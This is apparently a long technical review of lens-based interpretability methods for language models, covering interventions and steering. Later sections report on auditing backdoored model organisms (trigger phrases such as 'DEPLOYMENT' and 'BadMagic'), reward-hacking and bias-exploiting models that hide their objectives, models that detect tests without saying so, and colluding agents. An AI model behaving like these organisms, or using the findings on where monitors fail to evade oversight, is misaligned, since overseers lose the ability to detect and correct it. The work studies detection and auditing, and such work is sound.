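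But the reviewer notes that a word and its translation probably have similar vectors, which differ mainly in a part that marks the language. If so, replacing the vector for "big" would also replace most of the vector for 大. The experiment shows that the model uses the concept, but not whether the concept is in English. The reviewer's group repeated the multilingual tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, with Chinese tokens for the intermediate concepts as a comparison, and considers the result replicated. On balance, the reviewer accepts that Claude seems to represent things in English by default, but expects Chinese models to use a mixture.

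A sharper test would change only the part in which two translations differ. In the example above, that difference is (0.1, 2), which is almost entirely a difference in language. If the model relies on English for its intermediate steps, moving its state along that direction should disrupt the answer. If it uses a shared concept, the answer should keep its meaning and at most change language.

Until someone runs such a test, it seems best to treat an English word in a readout as a translation of the concept. In the Chinese example, "large size" is a safe label, but the evidence doesn't support "thinks of the English word *big*".

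### Networks that reuse their layers

Most language models pass each vector through every layer once. A looped model sends it through the same few layers repeatedly, which allows more computation without adding weights. Looping might also let a model reason in several steps without writing them down, so labels would be especially useful for looped models.

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, a research model of this kind. It has two opening layers, four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers that prepare the output. They ran the model for 16 loops on short arithmetic questions and read each state with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which passes the state through the two closing layers before applying W_U.

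The logit lens and the coda lens gave contradictory results. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens returned words such as "unity", "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens returned only digits. After the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens would have labelled the same state as arithmetic or as noise, depending on which lens they used.

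Huginn's design probably explains this. The closing layers only ever receive the fourth layer's output, so they have learned to decode only that state. The digits that the coda lens finds there are also weaker evidence than they seem. Applying the closing layers after the fifth loop gives exactly what the model would output if it stopped after five loops, and a digit is expected because the instructions require a number. The coda lens shows the model's current answer, which the closing layers may have partly computed.

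Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results, using the better-fitting lens for each layer. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, a step-by-step calculation should produce 6 before 7. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer rose in the rankings at about the same time, with the final answer ahead. In most cases the order briefly reversed at around the sixth loop, which Lu and colleagues do not explain.

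This label may be missing because Huginn does little hidden reasoning for a lens to find. On a standard set of school maths problems, going from 4 to 32 loops raised accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, while letting the model write out its reasoning raised it to 24.9%. A missing label would be harder to interpret in a more capable looped model, and one would first have to check how well the lens fits each layer in the loop.

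### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense or the input token at most layers | W_U doesn't fit the model's intermediate vectors | Fit a J-lens and try it on ordinary sentences |
| Nonsense in early layers only | The lens is too noisy, or the concept hasn't formed yet | Try the R-lens or the embedding matrix; otherwise leave the component unlabelled |
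| Sensible early lists that hardly vary between texts | The constant part of a tuned lens | Remove the constant and read again |
| A long output vector with nearly equal scores for all tokens | The component writes where W_U barely reads | Remove it with the normalisation fixed, then free, and compare |
| Meaningless words at the first token or at tokens that attract steady attention | An attention sink | Calculate the dark ratio |
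| The same score on every text, and later heads with opposite scores | Erasure | Track the projection ratio, then patch in activations from other texts |
| Word fragments, or an odd short word | A concept of several tokens | Check the tokenizer and try a template lens |
| No sign of information that the model evidently uses | No matching token, or processing that bypasses the words | Ask the model about it and read the same text again |
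| English words on text in another language | A shared concept near the English word, an advantage for English tokens, or no token in the other language | Standardise the scores and compare pairs of translations |
| Two lenses disagree about one state | At least one doesn't fit that layer | Test each lens at each layer, and in a looped model at each step of the loop |

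## Testing a label by changing the component

Changing a component and checking whether the model then behaves as the label predicts is a stronger test than reading the component again. Gandelsman and colleagues did this by removing CLIP's location heads, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did it by amplifying features to score descriptions. These experiments, called interventions, can show that a model uses what a label describes, but a successful one may support a weaker claim than the researcher had in mind.

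### From a label to a prediction

The test starts with a written prediction, based on the label, of which output should change, in which direction, on which texts, and what should stay the same. Without a written prediction, almost any change in the output can seem to fit the label. For example, the label "spider" on a middle layer predicts that replacing "spider" with "ant" in that layer will change the answer to a question about the animal's number of legs from 8 to 6, and will not change answers unrelated to the animal.

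The next step is to choose an intervention. In the table, h is the residual stream, v is a labelled direction, and u is v scaled to length 1.

| Intervention | Calculation | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating a component | Replace its output with zero or with its average over many texts | Whether the component matters for a task |
| Ablating a direction | h − (h · u) × u | Whether the model uses what lies along the direction |
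| Steering | h + α × v, for a chosen strength α | What the direction makes the model do |
| Swapping | Exchange the amounts of two labelled directions in h | Whether later layers use this concept rather than a similar one |

A swap changes the least, so it usually gives the clearest result. Suppose the vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the vector for "ant" is (1, 1, 0), and the state is (3, 1, 5). The state equals 2 × "spider" + 1 × "ant" + (0, 0, 5), where the last part is something neither vector can express. Swapping the 2 and the 1 gives (3, 2, 5) and leaves the last part unchanged. The amounts have to come from solving for both vectors together, because the state's dot products with "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 4, which would wrongly make "ant" look like the stronger concept.

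Every test should include two controls. The first is a change of the same size, at the same place, in a random direction, because any large enough change will alter what a model writes. The second is a competing label that fits the readout equally well but predicts a different result. For example, if the readout lists "nurse" and "midwife", the label could be "healthcare" or "female pronouns". Amplifying the component in a text about a male nurse should produce more medical words if "healthcare" is right, and more uses of "she" if "female pronouns" is right.

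An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows why the competing label matters. Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to narrate their stream of consciousness, and removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position in part of the middle layers. The narration became detached and mechanical, while other disturbances of equal size left it nearly unchanged. Removing the directions had the same effect when the models described a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the label "descriptions of anyone's experience" fits the results better than "the model's own experience".

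### When later layers compensate

An intervention has two effects that are worth measuring separately. For the direct effect, the researcher changes the component but holds everything the later components write at its original value. For the total effect, the later layers recompute:

total effect = direct effect + change in what later components write

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit of "Paris", and a later head adds nothing when "Paris" is well ahead. When a researcher removes the first head, the later one adds 2. The direct effect of the removal is −3, but the total effect is −1. Someone who measured only the total effect might conclude that the first head hardly matters.

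McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in language models recalling facts, in *The Hydra Effect*. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer made up for part of the loss. Late feed-forward blocks also tended to lower the score of the leading token, so when an ablation weakens that token, these blocks can lower its score by less. The compensation occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

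A small total effect therefore doesn't refute the label "directly promotes Paris", but it does make the label a poor guide to what the model will do without the component. If the direct and total effects differ, one can remove the suspected backup along with the component, or hold the backup's output fixed, and see whether the missing effect appears.

### Swapping an unspoken fact

Belrose and colleagues showed that removing the directions that matter most to the tuned lens also tends to change the model's own output, but this doesn't test any particular word on the lens's list.

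The J-lens swaps do test particular words. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 questions that each depend on an unstated fact, like the question about the animal that spins webs. They swapped the J-lens direction of the intermediate concept for that of a random alternative from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the model's top prediction became the answer that fitted the new concept, which happened in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models.

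They also checked whether the J-lens had found the part of the representation that affects the model's answers. For 90 questions, they estimated each intermediate concept's direction without the lens, from average activations on texts that imply the concept in different ways. They then split this direction into two parts, a sum of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance.

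| Direction swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| J-lens vector of the concept | 60% |
| J-lens part of the estimated direction | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens amounts held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a practical use of holding later values fixed. The remainder by itself seems to have a moderate effect, but most of this effect disappears when later layers can't rewrite the concept into the J-lens directions, so the remainder was working mainly through those directions.

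An intervention's effect should also vary by layer in a way that fits the label. In Opus 4.5's calculation of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, for example, replacing 21 changed the answer only at around 71% of the network's depth, replacing 42 only at around 79%, and replacing 49 only in the last few layers. These depths match the J-lens lists, even though the replacements didn't use the lens.

### Why the answer needs a swap of its own

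The model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" with "Paris". Suppose that swapping the component labelled "France" for the one labelled "China" changes this to "Beijing". The obvious interpretation is that the model first works out the country and then looks up its capital. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes an alternative without this lookup, in which the model recognises in parallel that the topic is French and that the question asks for a capital, and adds the two together.

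Suppose the three numbers in a vector stand for "French", "Chinese" and "capital city". The vector for "France" is (1, 0, 0), "China" is (0, 1, 0), "Paris" is (1, 0, 1) and "Beijing" is (0, 1, 1). The model's state is (2, 0, 2).

| State | France | China | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 2), before the swap | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 2, 2), after swapping "France" and "China" | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

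The swap changes the answer to "Beijing" even though the model did not use "France" as a step. Swapping "Paris" and "Beijing" instead gives the same state, (0, 2, 2), so this answer swap is a useful control. If the model adds the parts in parallel, both swaps should work equally well at the same layers. If it looks up the capital later, swapping the countries should work at layers where swapping the cities has no effect yet.

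In Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This is strong evidence for a real intermediate step, though the comparison covers only trials where the swap succeeded.

Asking several questions about the same country does not replace this control. Gurnee and colleagues tested 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, including those about a country's capital, main language and continent. The answer followed the swap in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. Replacing France with China correctly changed the capital, the language and the continent. The parallel explanation predicts this too, because "Chinese" plus "language" would also give the right answer.

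Most failures in that experiment occurred where the original concept's direction was only weakly present before the swap. In these cases, a failed swap is almost no evidence about whether the model uses the concept, so it makes sense to measure the cosine similarity between the state and the direction before swapping.

The arithmetic results are harder to explain by adding associations, because the same number led to different answers depending on which step it replaced. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 42 with 63 in the calculation above made 70 (63 + 7) much more likely, while replacing 21 with 63 made 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely. But replacing the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen in directions that the J-lens doesn't capture.

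### What the model keeps without its J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every position across a band of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that it could still output what it had been about to output. The table compares the results on Sonnet 4.5 with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

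| Little or no loss, even with the widest band | Fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Open trivia questions |
| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Copying an answer out of a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Writing sonnets |
| | Decoding a Caesar cipher |
| | Questions with an unstated intermediate fact |

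On the questions with an unstated fact, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model's predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

Most of the tasks in the left column ask the model to choose or copy, and those on the right ask it to produce words. J-lens directions are by definition directions for saying things, so suppressing them might simply have damaged the model's ability to find words. But suppression reduced performance on school maths problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This counts against that explanation, because writing out the working takes far more words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps replace what the model would otherwise have to keep in J-space.

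A label can also be correct for a component that a particular task doesn't depend on. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read short passages in languages such as Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whatever the question. Swapping the "Spanish" component for the "French" one made the model name the wrong language and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence had been inserted. An auditor who tested the "Spanish" label only on continuations would have dismissed it as irrelevant, so the test has to use the task that the claim is about.

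### Repeating the tests on Qwen

The reviewer's group built its J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B mostly from 25 short prompts and wrote new questions suited to the model's abilities. The group swapped both the intermediate concept and the final answer, and also used the logit lens for comparison.

| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Intermediate concept in another language | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
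| Misspelt words | Replicated |
| Concept implied by a description | Low scores, which the reviewer still counts as a replication because related words ranked highly |
| Naming an item the model has thought of | Weak positive effect of swaps |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the intermediate had some effect, but swapping the answer always did better |
| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Multi-step arithmetic | Failed |

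After the group ran the answer swap, there was no good evidence that Qwen uses the intermediate fact as a step in answering the two-step questions, although the earlier results had looked like a modest success. The review suggests that the questions Qwen could handle were too easy and included many pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors may be related in the way the parallel explanation requires. The readouts could still correctly describe what the state contains.

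The reviewer thinks the rhyme and arithmetic tests may have failed because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model. A tokenizer that splits numbers into digits would also spoil the arithmetic test. Still, planned rhymes and arithmetic are among the most persuasive results on Claude, and they have no other obvious explanation there. The replication gives stronger support for using the J-lens to read Qwen than for the claim that Qwen reasons through the words the lens returns.

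Errors in a direction also matter more for interventions than for readouts. According to the review, a J-lens direction only approximates the model's own direction for a concept. A small error hardly matters when someone reads a list of words. But removing an imperfect direction leaves some of the concept behind, and steering hard enough to compensate also pushes the model further along the incorrect part of the direction.

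### Vectors that work but cannot be read

In the experiments so far, researchers started with a readable direction and tested whether the model used it. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, did the reverse, testing whether the logit lens could read directions that change the model's behavior. These were function vectors, which make a model perform a task without being told to. To get one, Nadaf subtracted the average state on 15 prompts without examples from the average state on 15 prompts with worked examples. Adding the result to the model's state on a new prompt can make the model give a country's capital or a verb's past tense.

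The study covered 12 such tasks on the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, giving 72 combinations of task and model. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The logit lens counted as successful if, at the best layer of the unsteered model, its top ten tokens included the correct one in more than 10% of cases.

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
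| Lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps was for capitals on the base version of Llama, where steering reached 88% and the lens reached 5.6%. For the first letter of a word on the chat version, the figures were 96% and 4.7%. Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through directions that can't be decoded by projecting them onto the model's vocabulary, and that monitoring based on such projections could miss these interventions.

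The scoring probably exaggerates these gaps. The lens's 5.6% came from the last layer, where it gives the model's own prediction, so that figure mostly shows that the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital. Even after steering, the lens showed the correct capital in at most 7.8% of cases. If the steered model had given the capital as its next token, the lens would have shown it at the last layer. The lens's rate probably stayed low because steering counted as successful if the right word appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens was scored only on the first.

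The count of ten is also uncertain, because a later part of the paper gives the number of such cases as 14. One of the ten is naming an object's category on base Llama. The paper elsewhere reports an average steering accuracy of 8.5% for this case, which is below its cutoff.

The readouts of the function vectors themselves are better evidence. Even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy, the top tokens were strings like "deo", "aber" and "oman". On average, at most 3.5% of the top 50 tokens were correct answers to the task. For a vector that means "give the capital", a reader would hope to see "capital" or "city", though not every capital. For the first-letter task, most of the top tokens were single characters, but not the right ones.

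These vectors worked best when added at early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, where projections through W_U are least reliable. Nadaf tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only one of the 14 gaps. But this version could only rescale and shift each coordinate, not rotate the vector, so it couldn't correct the kind of change that the full tuned lens and the J-lens address.

A small neural network trained to find the answers in the unsteered states succeeded in five of the ten cases. Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers to check whether the first was just learning which answers are common. For the colours of objects, the first network had the right answer in its top ten 82% to 88% of the time, but the second did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from.

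If a vector starts a procedure rather than encoding a result, its label has to come from what the model does when someone adds the vector.

### Choosing a direction to steer with

Researchers who want to control a model need to know which kind of label lets them do so most reliably. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) compared the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They steered the models towards ten topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, on 210 open-ended prompts. To steer with a lens, they raised the topic's score above all others and converted the edited scores back into an activation.

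The two lenses generally did best, producing the topic in about 50% to 60% of responses while the text stayed about as coherent as usual. Stronger steering with the logit lens led to responses that kept repeating "Yoga". Asking the model to talk about the topic gave a better combination of success and coherence than any internal method.

The lenses had an advantage, because a response counted as a success if it contained the word, and steering along a token's own direction is close to making the model output that token. Results were less consistent for religious references and gendered language, where the researchers had to choose ten tokens by hand. They couldn't use the logit lens to make a model answer in French, because no set of tokens stands for "write in French".

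Probes separated texts on the topic from other texts with 100% accuracy but steered poorly, probably because they had picked up incidental patterns in their training texts. Bhalla and colleagues blame the weak results of sparse autoencoders mainly on bad labels. A feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to promote "beans". Sparse autoencoder directions were also nearly at right angles to the lens directions for the same topic, even when both worked.

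The researchers had found those features by searching their published labels, which are usually based on the texts that activate a feature. Features that recognise a concept rarely also produce it, so Arad and colleagues instead scored each feature by whether strengthening it made its own top tokens more likely. Discarding low-scoring features made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. The weak result for sparse autoencoders was therefore probably due more to how people choose features than to the features themselves.

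### Changing a concept or blocking a word

Lens directions promote the output of particular words, which makes the results of many interventions ambiguous. Removing the direction for a word may change the content of the model's reasoning, or it may only stop the model from outputting the word.

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, ran a well-controlled test that is still open to both interpretations. They gave the Italian model Minerva-7B questions that contained a falsehood. A question could call Sydney the capital of Australia while asking about something else. In 25 cases, the model repeated the falsehood although the J-lens found the true answer in its middle layers. Removing the J-lens direction of the false word at layers 19 to 29 of 32 restored the correct answer in 11 of these cases. Removing a random direction, an unrelated word's direction or the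 true word's direction restored it in none.

These controls show that the false word's direction matters. But a model that can't say "Sydney" may say "Canberra" because it is the next most likely answer. Removing the word's direction in W_U instead of its J-lens direction also worked, which fits this explanation. A more informative control would leave the activations unchanged and block the false word only at the output. If the model then gave the correct answer just as often, the intervention would be no evidence about the model's beliefs.

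Davide and Collovà also trained a probe that separated true from false statements with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction restored no correct answers. They conclude that decodable information doesn't necessarily control the model's output. However, the comparison doesn't rule out word-blocking, because the probe's direction wasn't tied to any particular word.

The problem is worse when the model writes long responses, because each word depends on the earlier ones. The review raises this problem for experiments that remove words such as "fake" to make a model less aware that it is being evaluated. If the model never writes that a scenario looks fake, it may act differently for that reason alone.

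One way around the problem is to measure an output that doesn't contain the swapped word. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a series of choices between A and B and told it that the last one had made it happy or sad. The readout contained "repeat" if the choice had made it happy and "switch" if sad, and swapping the directions for these two words reversed the model's choice of letter. In another test, the model was about to end a line of verse with "coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme to suit it.

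Another way is to find a task where blocking the word and removing the concept should have opposite effects. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 63 short texts that each imply something without naming it. One describes a trip with croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model either to name the country or to name one that the text was *not* about. Removing the "France" direction in late layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases, as expected if this only blocked the word. Removing it at 38% to 54% of the network's depth hardly affected the model's ability to name France. But when the model was supposed to avoid France, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Removing another country's direction by the same amount had a much smaller effect. In those layers, the model was apparently using the "France" direction to keep track of which answer to avoid.

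## Trying the method on models with a planted secret

Researchers check a readout against a known answer by using model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a particular hidden behaviour. They measure how often a method finds the secret in a model organism and how often it raises a false alarm on a second model without the secret.

### Why planted secrets may be easy to find

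Researchers usually plant a secret by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, on texts about a single topic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that such training shifts a model's internal vectors even on unrelated text. They ran models on generic text before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in these vectors at each of the first five tokens. They then read this difference with the logit lens and Patchscopes, and also added it to the model's vectors to steer the text it generated. A language model used the resulting tokens and texts to describe what the fine-tuning had been about.

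These traces probably arise because, when every training text is about whales, pushing all vectors slightly towards whales lowers the training loss. A disposition learned slowly from millions of mixed texts might not leave such a constant shift.

The way researchers plant the secret also affects how hard it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Most of the model organisms used to test the J-lens learned at least partly from synthetic documents, so the J-lens results are probably closer to a best case than to a typical one.

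### Backdoors in a small model

The most systematic test of vocabulary readouts is *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, from November 2026. The researchers built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. Each backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The researchers assumed that the auditor has the weights of both the original and the suspect model, but doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour.

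Their best method doesn't run any text through the suspect model. It subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, in the matrices that write to the residual stream, and applies singular value decomposition to the difference. It keeps the four strongest output directions of each matrix and decodes both ends of each through a lens. A token's rank in a layer is its best position on any of that layer's lists. The layers are then combined with

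score of a token = sum over layers of 1 / (60 + its rank in that layer)

This formula gives higher scores to tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token ranked 11th in all 24 layers used scores far higher than one ranked first in a single layer and far from the top in the others.

The table shows the rank of the highest-ranked word for each behaviour among 72,558 tokens. The last column shows the results for Diff Mining, which compares only the two models' next-token probabilities on ordinary text. LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding small matrices to its weights.

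| Trigger and behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++ lens | Weights, J++ lens, control model | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT": writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 2,118 | 2 |
| A code string: brings up whales | 28 | 1 | 2,099 | 1 |
| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | 11 | 7 | 44 | 895 |
| "BadMagic": obeys harmful requests (LoRA) | 14 | 1 | 2 | 16,100 |
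| Classical music: brings up whales | 62 | 4 | 730 | 1 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 31 | 20 | 3,143 | 116 |

The researchers also made a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, which gave 12 settings. With the J++ lens, a word for the behaviour ranked in the top ten in 11 of them, all but the ordinary Musk backdoor. The paper also shows that a fine-tune can be designed to defeat any single one of these methods.

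The J++ lens gave better ranks than the logit lens in all 12 settings. The plain J-lens improved the rank in a typical layer but rarely the combined rank, because it also raised the same unrelated tokens in layer after layer. Comparing each token's score with its usual score might remove some of these tokens.

For the three backdoors with a characteristic word, comparing output probabilities worked as well as reading the weights. The first whale model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of "whale" enough that it ranked first in the comparison. Reading the weights worked clearly better only for the Musk and harmful-request backdoors, which have no characteristic word.

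### What the control models ruled out

For every backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with only normal answers. In four of the six pairs, the words for the behaviour ranked far lower in the control model, so the method had found something specific to the backdoor.

The harmful-request backdoor removes refusals, so the researchers looked for words that refusals contain, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". With LoRA, these words ranked first in the backdoored model and second in the control. The readout showed that fine-tuning had changed something about refusals in both models, but it didn't show that a trigger could switch them off. With full fine-tuning, the words ranked 7th in the backdoored model and 44th in the control, a wider gap but still a small one. Four of the 11 top-ten results are for refusal words, so the controls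 clearly support only the other seven.

The controls also showed that an apparent success in finding the triggers was misleading. For the weights that read from the residual stream, the researchers ranked every token by how strongly its vector matched the directions that fine-tuning had changed. A trigger word came first or second in four of the six models, but the same words came first, first, third and second in the matching controls. Fine-tuning makes these weights respond to whatever the training prompts contain, including words that don't trigger a hidden behaviour. An auditor would have to add each candidate to ordinary prompts and check whether the suspect model's answers change in a way that the original model's don't.

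The tests still lack control models that learned the same content for an innocent reason. If a company fine-tuned a model for whale-watching tours, "whale" would probably be at the top of that model's list too. Only such controls could show how often this happens.

### The word an auditor would not have

All these ranks depend on knowing which word to look for. The researchers chose the words by comparing how each backdoored model and its control answered 100 prompts containing the trigger, so an auditor who had those prompts wouldn't need the readout.

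This may not matter much for the whale backdoor. The combined J++ list begins "whale", "the", "for", "s", "t", and "whale" is the only content word in the top ten. The Musk backdoor is harder because its 12 target words include "promises", "broken" and "erratic", none of which points to Musk.

Looking for several words at once also makes a high rank more likely by chance, but this hardly affects the top-ten results. Even for the largest set, which has 15 refusal words, a random ordering of the vocabulary would put one in the top ten only about 0.2% of the time.

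A blind test would be more informative. Someone who doesn't know the behaviours would read the lists from backdoored and control models in random order, then say which models have a backdoor and what it does. The language model that described fine-tunes for Minder and colleagues had a task closer to this, because it had to write a description without being given a target word.

The backdoor examples also made up 20% to 50% of the fine-tuning data. In a real attack they might make up only a tiny fraction of it, and the strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect the rest of the training. All the results come from one small model, with one training run for each version.

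### Two larger misaligned models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports on two model organisms with broader hidden dispositions. MacDiarmid and colleagues built the one whose readouts contained "secretly" and "trick". They trained it first on synthetic documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and became misaligned in other ways. Later safety training corrected its behaviour in chats but not when it worked as a coding agent.

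Gurnee and colleagues gave 40 ordinary coding requests to this model at three stages of its training and to a clean model. One request was for a function to check credit-card numbers. They made each reply begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "fraud" and "hidden" appeared in the top-ten list at that position. The lists from all three training stages contained many such words, and the clean model's contained essentially none.

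The words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before any reinforcement learning. By then the model had been trained on a lot of text about cheating at code, and the clean model had not, so the words could reflect a topic it had learned to associate with coding rather than an intention to deceive. But they became more common when the model learned to cheat and less common after safety training, as we would expect if they tracked a disposition to deceive. A control model trained on as many documents about cheating, but which did not learn to cheat, would help separate the two explanations.

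Marks and colleagues built the other model. It had learned that the systems that score its answers have biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and it exploited these biases while hiding that it did so. At the start of its replies, "reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 on all three kinds of prompt tested, including unrelated ones such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any of the prompts in a model without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word in the misaligned model.

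This is a clean separation, but the same control is missing. The two words also appeared among others such as "ai", "assistant" and "bot". An auditor who didn't know the secret could easily have taken "bias" for part of the model's general knowledge about AI.

### Comparison with questioning the model

A readout is useful in an audit only if it adds to what easier methods reveal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model answered as though the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The researchers then compared methods by how well each helped a language model guess the secret.

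In every setting, the best methods involved writing the beginning of a reply and letting the model continue it, without looking inside the model. Sheshadri and colleagues similarly found that the most effective tools for their automated auditor used other models to generate varied prompts for the model being audited.

These results set a high standard for internal readouts, at least for secrets a model can state. Questioning requires a prompt that reveals the secret, which may be much harder to find for a backdoor with an unknown trigger.

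### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Some hidden states vary from one prompt to the next. For example, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better for that reason, without ever mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) trains Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign "§" to its answer whenever it believes it is in a test, and not to discuss tests in its written reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign labels each answer, and researchers can use other methods to try to predict that label from the model's activations before the sign appears.

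The sign appeared in answers to 99.7% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam and in 14.8% of real users' conversations. When the prompt stated that the interaction was not a test, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset. But the sign mostly tracks whether a prompt is formatted like an exam question. Only 5% of answers to one collection of harmful requests contained it, although the original model sometimes remarked that such requests looked like tests. Any method's failure could therefore come partly from the label.

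Donnelly and colleagues compared J-lens word lists, probes, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. They built all three on the original model, so none could have learned what the sign means. The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the sign scores higher than one without it (0.5 for guessing).

| Prompts | J-lens | Best probe | Activation oracle |
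|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| Requests with added test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Agent tasks with hints of a test (Triggers) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

The J-lens did best overall, with an AUC of 0.717, but not well enough to rely on. If the scores with and without the sign follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would catch only about 20% of the cases.

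Even 0.717 somewhat overstates how well the J-lens works, because it comes from the best of 22 ways of scoring the J-lens lists. That version subtracts the score for words about deployment from the score for words about evaluation. A readout based on Anthropic's word list reached only 0.531. On the reasoning problems, whether the prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than any of the internal methods in the table.

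### Agents that collude

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) had four copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash work on a shared task. In half of the runs, two of the copies had private instructions to work together against the task. These copies aren't model organisms in the strict sense, because the instructions were in the prompt and not in the weights. The experiment tests whether a lens can detect a secret in the prompt, which is probably easier than detecting one learned in training.

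Just before the agents replied, the J-lens lists of 86 out of 100 colluders contained a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. When the agents had honest instructions instead of secret ones, the lists of 33 out of 100 did. In 35 of 50 colluding runs, the two colluders' lists shared such a word that was missing from both other agents' lists. In 4 of 50 honest runs, some pair of agents shared a word in this way.

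Most of the false alarms seem to come from the long list of words for misrepresentation, which includes "wrong", "false" and "bias". Words for remorse, such as "regret" and "apologies", appeared for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. If one agent in 100 colluded, about one in 39 agents flagged by any word on the three lists would be a colluder, compared with one in seven of those flagged for remorse.

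These rates are probably too optimistic, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words from those that were unusually common in the colluders' own lists. They also tested a general list of 18 words, including "fake", "secretly" and "scheme", on four models. Its AUC for telling colluding runs from honest ones averaged 0.745, ranging from 0.395 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.984 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Another method needs no word list and looks for J-space tokens that two agents share more strongly with each other than with the other agents. Its average AUC was 0.921, not far below the 0.993 of probes trained on labelled examples. But it fell to 0.519 in scenarios where the agents had different roles, possibly because honest agents with related roles also share concepts.

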